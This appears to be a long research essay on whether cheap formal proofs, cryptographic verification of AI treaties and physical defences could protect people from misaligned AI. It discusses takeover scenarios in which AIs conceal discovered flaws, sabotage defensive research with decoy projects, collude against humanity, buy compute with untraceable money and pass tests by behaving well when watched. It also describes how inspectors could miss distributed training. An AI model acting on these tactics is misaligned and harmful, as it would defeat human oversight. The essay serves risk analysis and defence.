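The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Hardly anyone would do that much work for ordinary software. In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still so expensive that companies rarely used it in their products.

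In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

The team started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned 239 of its tests into mathematical statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes each statement as a claim that the compiled test program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test. Claude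 wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

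The comparison with seL4 overstates what Claude achieved, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. A library could pass all 239 tests and still accept a forged signature. However, the project also included some stronger proofs. In one, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard.

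The main proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, contains all its own code and runs on a correctly working RISC-V chip. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof covering everything one program does on an x86 chip under Linux. Both projects checked the finished machine code, so their proofs don't depend on the software that translated the programmer's text into it.

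AI is unusually well suited to this work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This seems to me the most important fact about verification for AI risk, because people could safely accept a correct proof from a misaligned AI, but very little else that it might produce.

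People would have to choose the statement to be proved themselves, or at least read it carefully, because an AI that chose it could leave a gap on purpose. They would also have to trust the checker, but checkers are small programs and people can use several. Novaknown reports that six of them accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why cheap proofs could favour defence

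Defenders who fix bugs one at a time can never be sure they have found them all. An attacker needs only one that they missed, and a better AI may find flaws that a weaker one overlooked. A proof that a program has no memory errors rules out all of them, however intelligent the attacker, as long as the proof matches the real machine. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes this case for moving from patches to proofs.

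Making proofs easier to write also helps with new code. When an AI writes a program, companies could require it to prove the program's important properties as well. The AI would have to repair the proof whenever somebody changed the program. Repairing proofs used to be one of the most tedious parts of verification.

Old software is much harder to secure. Hospitals, factories and power companies run programs that nobody fully understands, on devices whose makers may no longer exist. Even when someone publishes a verified replacement, each owner must install it, and may have to switch off important equipment to do so.

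Verifying part of a system reduces the risk of a successful attack but does not remove it. Suppose an attacker can reach 100 parts of a system, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 63 percent. Verifying 50 of the parts lowers it to 39 percent, and verifying 90 lowers it to 10 percent. Defenders can do better if they verify the parts that keep the others separate. For example, if the kernel, which keeps programs separate, is sound, an attacker who takes over a program that displays photographs may still be unable to reach the program that stores passwords.

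*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the results adopted, as one of the safer investments. For reducing AI risk in particular, the best places to start seem to be the computers that store model weights and the software that monitors or shuts down models. There are far fewer of these systems than computers in the world, and a handful of companies own most of them.

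AI companies let their models write code and run experiments inside the companies' own systems, so a misaligned model may already have the permissions it needs to cause harm. Even a perfectly verified program will carry out a permitted command. Besides verifying their software, companies would have to give their models fewer permissions, which makes the models less useful.

### What AI has done to security so far

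AI can now find flaws in the mathematics of cryptography as well as in programs. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had discovered a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had come through two years of expert review. Mythos needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

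Anthropic explains that the attack effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but doubling the key length to restore security would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

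This was a success for defence, since nobody had yet used HAWK to protect anything. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, where one of the design teams is based, presents the discovery as showing both the promise of AI and the difficulty of securing the future. Anthropic also reported an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and doesn't break the full version. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

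RSA with 1024-bit keys is more worrying, because some old systems still use it. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with human cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys of this length with less computation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Owners of old systems already had good reason to replace their 1024-bit keys before this discovery.

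More serious news came a month later, on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards, which use different mathematics. Both now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

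The companies and the US government have not said which methods are weak. This gives owners time to replace those methods but leaves them unable to judge their own risk. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to make a major upgrade, and that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has halted AI cryptography research at the laboratories, which he considers unwise and unlikely to work. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

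Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now means being able to change encryption methods quickly, whichever one is in use. That seems right, except that changing methods doesn't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. Whoever recorded them can still read them if the old method is broken.

### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

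Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at hacking. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could use a similar model, and afterwards they depended partly on those safeguards.

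Anthropic's models have found many flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of them, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the figures for the spring.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
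| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Over those roughly five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports, and each fix would protect only the people who install it. Some of the reports will be wrong, since Anthropic sent more than 3,000 without an outside check, but outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they examined.

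Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), about a project that uses OpenAI's Codex to look for bugs, concludes that finding them is now the easy part. For now this favours attackers, because they can use a flaw on the day an AI finds it, while defenders have to confirm it, repair it without breaking anything else, and wait for everyone to update. AI can speed up the repair, but many of the delays come from people.

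Over several years the advantage could move to defenders, because they can examine and change their own source code. They can also use formal proofs to verify the code, which don't help an attacker. Much depends on whether governments and large companies pay to replace old systems. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, most of that work will not be finished.

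Giving defenders a head start also works less well against a misaligned AI than against criminals. Criminals have to wait until a company releases a model or somebody steals it. A misaligned model has its abilities from the day its developer trains it, before any outside defender has seen them. Anthropic and OpenAI used models that nobody else had access to when they found the weaknesses they announced in December. If one of those models had been misaligned and had concealed a weakness it found, defenders across the internet would not have known about it. Defenders would do better to have the most important systems verified before the next model exists.

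### What could go wrong

Attackers can use defenders' bug-finding tools to find the same bugs. Funding a better bug-finder and releasing it to everyone may therefore do harm for a year or two, while maintainers fix the bugs it finds. Proof tools are safer to speed up, although a failed proof can also point to a bug, as in the bank example. A funder could reduce the danger by also paying for repairs.

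Secure software protects whoever controls the computer. If a misaligned AI took over a well-defended data centre, people would find it harder to break back in, so they would need a physical way to cut the power.

Cryptography also made digital money possible. A bank must check its customers' identities, but anyone with a private key can hold a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, and the signature on a payment doesn't show whether a person or a program made it. A misaligned AI could use such money to rent computers or to hire people who didn't know whom they were working for.

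A misaligned AI could earn money by trading or doing online work, or it could steal it. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an advanced AI chip cost $2 an hour to rent, that sum would pay for about 85,000 chips for a year. Stolen cryptocurrency would be harder to spend than to steal, because investigators can often follow stolen coins through Bitcoin's public record of payments, and many exchanges check identities before they pay out ordinary money.

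Currencies designed to hide who paid whom would remove much of that protection. Many supporters of other defensive uses of cryptography want these currencies because they also shield dissidents and ordinary people from surveillance. Governments could leave the currencies alone and require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers are, however they pay. This would not stop an AI from paying people to help it.

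## Can cryptography help rivals check each other's limits on AI?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that they left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. Violations of limits on AI are hard to detect too. A government or company might accept a limit if its rivals did too, but it can't see what their data centres are doing, and nobody wants to show their models to a competitor.

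Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, wrote that draft agreement. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so stopping alone would achieve little.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the developer claims, for example that a training run used no more computing than the rules allow, or that the model serving customers is the one that passed its safety tests. They must also confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Cryptography helps mostly with declared work, and it can't locate a hidden data centre.

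### Signed reports from secure chips

The simplest tool uses a digital signature and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its software is genuine. It then computes a hash of the model it has loaded, signs the hash with its key and sends it to the inspector. If the hash matches that of the approved model, the inspector knows which model is running without having seen its weights. The chip could also sign and send a count of the operations it has done.

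Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that Nvidia's H100 chip already has many of the parts needed for such reports. But as of April, the reports did not yet cover many chips working together, and the largest training runs use thousands. A chip's location may be easier to report. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

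The weakness is that the chip's owner can take it apart. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected area in Intel's processors, and anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign false reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the chip in an enclosure that wipes the key if someone opens it. Ansari thinks inspectors should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals on nuclear material, since no hardware will resist every attack by a government. China and the United States would also each have to trust that the other's chips contained no back door.

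### A sealed record and a random check

Inspectors could instead check a sample of the work. The developer first makes a commitment, which keeps a record secret but prevents anyone from changing it later.

Suppose a company divides a training run into 10,000 segments. For each segment, it records the model's state at the start and end and which data it used. It hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash is left. It gives that final 32-byte hash to the inspectors. If they later ask for segment 6,208, the company hands over the record and 14 hashes, which are enough to recompute the final one. If the company has altered the record since then, the result won't match the hash the inspectors hold.

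The inspectors must choose the segments after the company has committed. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific training runs, chooses them at random using data that does not exist until then, such as the next block of a blockchain. Two rival governments could also each commit to a secret number, then reveal and combine the two numbers, so that neither controls the choice.

The inspectors then re-run the chosen segments and compare the results. If a fraction p of the segments is false, one check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p. The chance of catching it in k independent checks is therefore

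1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

Checking 300 of the 10,000 segments takes about 3 percent as much computing as the original run. Saving all the records requires a lot of storage, but the storage is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

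The bottom row is a problem because a cheat may need only one false segment. A company could train a compliant model for show, then swap in a different one at a single step. Sixty random checks would catch that about once in 170 attempts, so inspectors should also examine every segment in which the weights moved unusually far. Their comparisons must allow for small differences, because rounding on AI chips can make two runs of the same training differ slightly.

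Several groups are working on versions of this. *OVIG* (2026) has the trainer commit to intermediate states before anyone picks the segments to replay, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes shorter fingerprints that would make it practical to record every step. But whoever replays a segment needs the developer's weights and data, so rivals would have to do it on a small cluster of computers that they both guard. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done.

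### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to share the weights. It proves that a statement is true, such as "this committed model produced this answer", and reveals nothing else.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work for neural networks. The developer rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, commits to the weights and every intermediate result, and answers the verifier's random challenges. The challenges work because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If a false result and the true one correspond to two such polynomials, a verifier who tests a random point from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities will almost certainly detect the difference. A method called sumcheck uses this fact to check a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds.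 Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the weights.

Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but making one takes far longer. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a month of fine-tuning would take about 80 years to prove on the same equipment. Frontier models are far larger, and training one from scratch takes much more computing than fine-tuning.

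Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the test, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (word fragments), proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This stops a developer from submitting one model for testing and claiming the result for another. It does not show that the model is safe, because a misaligned model could pass by behaving well whenever it detected signs of a test, and the proof of its score would still be valid.

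| Tool | Extra cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip reports | small | available for single chips; not secure against a government |
| Commitment and random checks | the share re-run, plus storage | research prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | about 1,000 times the work | shown for models of up to 13 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run | prohibitive | not practical |

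Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which means between 2032 and 2034 if work started now. The AI Futures Project forecasts superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, these chips would come too late unless governments had already slowed AI down by other means.

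### What inspectors could do now

Two cruder tools would not require new chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could reveal training in a data centre whose operator claimed only to be running finished models. Chips that train a model together work in a regular rhythm, which shows up in their power use. The method caught most hidden runs within a day, even when the operator tried to disguise them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

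MIRI's agreement relies on even simpler methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that many, and Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 66 times that many. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

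To enforce this, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Countries would register these clusters within 120 days, announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead, and let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. That is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

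Inside the data centres, the coalition would use inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work. If inspectors still could not tell whether a cluster was obeying the rules, its owner would have to turn it off, which they can check without cryptography.

All of these measures have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and American nuclear power stations have resident government inspectors. Better cryptography would add privacy. Under the draft, a developer must let inspectors see all its training code and data for a monitored run, which few companies or armies would want to do. With reliable secure chips, inspectors would need to see less, and more chips could stay on.

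### What the inspectors could miss

A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. A site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Small sites matter because developers are learning to train one model across many of them. MIRI's own study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), concludes that a determined developer could exceed the agreement's limit using only clusters too small to require registration. Training this way would be inefficient, and a run lasting months would give inspectors more chances to find it. The study recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and using whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

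Whistleblowers may be the best of these because they need no new technology. If a secret project employs 500 people and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 99 percent. If the state picks loyal staff and frightens them, so that each has only a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one report drops to 39 percent. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and spying as three of their six layers of verification, alongside secure chips, network taps and sensors. They want the layers to be independent, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them.

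Research is harder to inspect than chips, and no cryptographic proof can show that nobody has thought of a better algorithm. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below even the level that MIRI wants to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes restricting research into better algorithms too. Coalition members would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

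Advances in AI have made this harder since MIRI wrote its draft. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers said that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that models now contribute a great deal to AI research, so inspectors would have to check what permitted models were being used for, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. The tools above are much better at telling training from ordinary use than at telling one use from another.

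The biggest obstacle is probably political will, which MIRI acknowledges is lacking. The United States and China have since reached some agreements on AI, but none of these limits training. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side explained how this would work.

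Better verification tools cannot make a government want a treaty, but they can weaken the objection that compliance can't be checked, whether a government raises it sincerely or as an excuse. The 1963 test ban suggests that what states can verify also affects how much they agree to ban.

### When privacy hides the work

The same technology can help people avoid inspection. An inspector can use a protected area on a chip to confirm which model is running there, but the protected area can also stop a cloud company from seeing what a customer is doing. Its effect on oversight depends on whether the rules require the chip to report to anyone.

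Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that spreading training across many places makes it harder to detect and shut down. They also say it could let hospitals, for example, train a model together without handing over patients' records, and could keep a few companies from controlling all advanced AI. Many supporters of d/acc like it for these reasons.

More efficient proofs of training could make it more practical for strangers to train a model together. Each participant needs to know that the others did their share, and *OVIG* addresses this by letting a committee check work done on someone else's computers. A method that helps governments trust each other's declared training runs could therefore also help volunteers build a model that has no owner to inspect and no single data centre to turn off. Funders who want to help governments without helping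 such volunteers would do better to pay for power meters, network recorders and jointly guarded clusters, which are of little use to anyone except inspectors.

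## Can such defences hold against a superintelligence?

A misaligned AI that couldn't get a virus past people's air filters might attack their software instead. If the software was secure, the AI might persuade somebody to let it in. A superintelligence might also do something nobody has thought of. The best-known dispute about whether defences could still hold is between Vitalik Buterin and *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

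In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the leading American company keeps using a misaligned AI despite warnings from its researchers, and the AI designs a successor that serves its goals. American and Chinese AIs gain control of both countries' new factories and weapons, then secretly agree to merge into one system. In mid-2030 that system infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

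### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) criticised the scenario's ending rather than its dates. He argued that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. This is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*'s own forecast that cures for cancer and ageing will exist by 2029. If technology advances that fast, he thinks, people should be able to protect themselves far better too.

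Buterin begins with disease. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection within hours by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce the number of people each patient infects by a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles from spreading.

A measles patient typically infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so his claim holds near the top of his range but not at the bottom. The scenario's diseases would be harder to stop because they cause no symptoms at first, and the tests would help only if they could recognise a new infection. Without the tests, the reduction would be sixfold, and each patient with a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three others.

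Buterin accepts that today's governments could not install all this by 2030. But he argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by then, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He admits that these defences would not stop mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, but doubts that either could kill everyone suddenly.

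He also expects defenders to win against hackers in the long run, because developers will have AIs that find the serious bugs before anyone releases a program. He bases this partly on a graph of falling bug rates from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. His better argument is that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligence can't make a critical program secure, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes.

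Buterin wants people to have AIs on their own devices that are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. Someone talking to a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less capable. Giving everyone such an AI in a few years would be very hard, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions. He also wants people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no AI can control all of it.

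Buterin hopes to deter an AI from starting a biological war, though he doesn't think people would come out of one unharmed. An AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might stop it from attacking. For this to work, local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must also be unable to hack all the defences at once, or to convince people that they don't need any.

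### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could build defences quickly enough to stop any particular attack. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. If the first superintelligences are misaligned, they can use their lead to arrange mergers with competitors or drive them out of business. In the AI 2027 scenario, the second-strongest AI, which is Chinese, is also misaligned.

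Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that the defensive technologies would then come from the same AIs they were meant to stop. Those AIs could fail to invent a crucial defence, or produce a poor version. Another commenter imagined an AI that creates a deadly virus and then designs filters that stop every virus except that one.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested that a company could catch this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the AI missed a great idea that the experts had found, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund many kinds of defensive projects to look cooperative and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Some employees would be suspicious, but they would struggle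 to convince everyone else. He accepted that the outcome would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

Davidson's check also depends on the experts having the good ideas themselves, so it would not reveal that an AI was holding back a defence no human could have thought of.

People can avoid much of this problem by building defences before AIs do most of the research. An AI that arrives in 2030 can't sabotage the design of a respirator that has been in a warehouse since 2028. Machine-checked proofs might also let people use software from an AI they don't trust. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks a superintelligence would get round such proofs by exploiting bugs in the checkers or by misleading people about what it had proved. Using several checkers would help with the bugs, but people could still misunderstand what had been proved.

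Even defences that stopped the diseases might not prevent an AI catastrophe. In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to control their own future in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack. By then the AI is advising most senior officials, and they don't want to give it up. Even if Buterin's defences deterred the AI from killing anyone in 2030, it would still be in charge.

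Kokotajlo made a similar point about France, which might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers but would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, suggested that a government could give different military units AIs from different companies. Kokotajlo thought the United States could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the country down in its race with China and officials would already trust the leading company's AI.

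### How far ahead would the strongest AI be?

Buterin's argument depends on the second-strongest AI being close behind the strongest. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs would lose if they were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI would put a careful company further behind than that.

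In late 2026 the best public models are very close in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index and was three points behind on another. This supports Buterin's side, but the companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and outsiders can't easily compare those.

A lead of a few months would also matter more if AI were speeding up research. At one point in *AI 2027*, the leading company makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. At that speed, a two-month lead amounts to nearly nine years of ordinary progress.

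Building factories takes longer than improving algorithms. Davidson thinks a six-month lead over rival AIs might not matter much, since an AI would need several years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. In the scenario, about two years pass between the start of the robot build-up and the attack. An aligned rival six months behind would have time to respond if it still had computers to run on. But defenders would also be slowed by having to install lamps and filters in millions of buildings.

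The forecasters have since become a little less confident that the transition will be extremely fast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that companies have to train an AI before they benefit from better software. This lowered its estimate of the chance of the fastest takeoffs.

A small gap doesn't help if all the leading AIs are misaligned. Suppose five companies are equally advanced and each has a 20 percent chance of aligning its AI. If their chances are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20 percent. Demski thinks the companies' results would be closely linked, because even hundreds of them would use similar methods and data.

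Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences would work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why none of them would side with people instead. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward. People could use the law to make their promise of a reward credible, whereas AIs plotting a coup would have little reason to trust each other. Finnveden agrees that people should try to make such deals, but doubts people would offer enough. He also thinks people would eventually be unable to judge which AIs were telling the truth.

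### A contest between aligned and misaligned AIs

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version of the *AI 2027* scenario in which three leading American companies are only a month apart. One produces an aligned AI, Elara-3. Another produces the misaligned Agent-4, which helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI.

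Elara-3 can tell the truth about itself, and its developer eventually gets most of America's computing power. But it has to obey the law and ask people before it does anything important. Agent-4, which has neither constraint, offers itself to dozens of governments, helps criminals so that the police will need its help too, and works with terrorists to make viruses. Where attacking is easier than defending, this freedom could matter more than Elara-3's extra computing power.

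The misaligned AIs still put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, so they negotiate. People keep the Earth but give up three quarters of the rest of the universe. The story's main author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs.

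In this story, better defences would have helped people even if they hadn't made an attack impossible. The misaligned AIs got a good deal because they could threaten enormous harm. If people had already had respirators and secure weapons systems, the threat would have been weaker and Elara-3 could have conceded less. The treaty that ends the crisis also depends on people having paid in advance for ways to check computer chips.

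Since 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has moved closer to Buterin on how widely to spread power. Its plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which would narrow the gap between AIs. It could also make the AIs' faults more alike, since every company could copy the same methods, but a company that solved alignment would have to share the solution too.

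EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes Buterin's reply to Scott Alexander about "Plan C", in which a company that seems safe gains a decisive lead, stops its rivals worldwide and solves alignment in private. Buterin warns that if several companies tried this, each would see the others as a danger and an arms race would follow. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would rather distribute defensive AI tools widely. He also suggests keeping parts of a model's weights in different countries, so that no organisation controls them all.

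Buterin is sympathetic to companies that publish their models' weights, because defenders everywhere can use the models. Attackers can use them too, and one commenter on Kokotajlo's post notes that people have already removed the safety training from many such models. Kokotajlo nevertheless agrees with Buterin that opposing open models has become riskier. An open model protects people from a more powerful closed one only if it is good enough to help them and is not misaligned.

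### Closing one route among several

A defence can work perfectly and still achieve little if the AI has another way to take over. Suppose a misaligned AI has five routes to power that each take a month, and people have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering its plan and shutting it down. Closing even four of the routes wouldn't help, because the AI could use the fifth just as quickly, and people would still have only a 5 percent chance of stopping it.

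Now suppose that one route takes a month and the other four take two years each. Closing the fast route gives people 24 months to discover the plan instead of one. If they have a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month, their chance of stopping the AI rises from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. The same defence can therefore help a great deal or not at all, depending on what else the AI could do.

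If an AI could keep trying different routes after a failure, closing one would help slightly even if the others were just as likely to work. With five routes that each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, the AI would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With four, the chance would be 94 percent.

Funders should therefore look for steps that many routes to catastrophe share. An AI planning a cyberattack, a pandemic or a coup has to run on computers somewhere, so a reliable way to turn those computers off could stop all three. Forcing the AI to take a slower or more visible route also helps, but only if somebody is watching and has the authority to act.

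Nobody has a complete list of the routes a superintelligence could use to attack. Demski thinks it would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of. In *AI #197*, written after the discovery of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to keep gaining abilities that people hadn't considered. He thinks anyone who lists the only things AI will do is starting from a bad premise.

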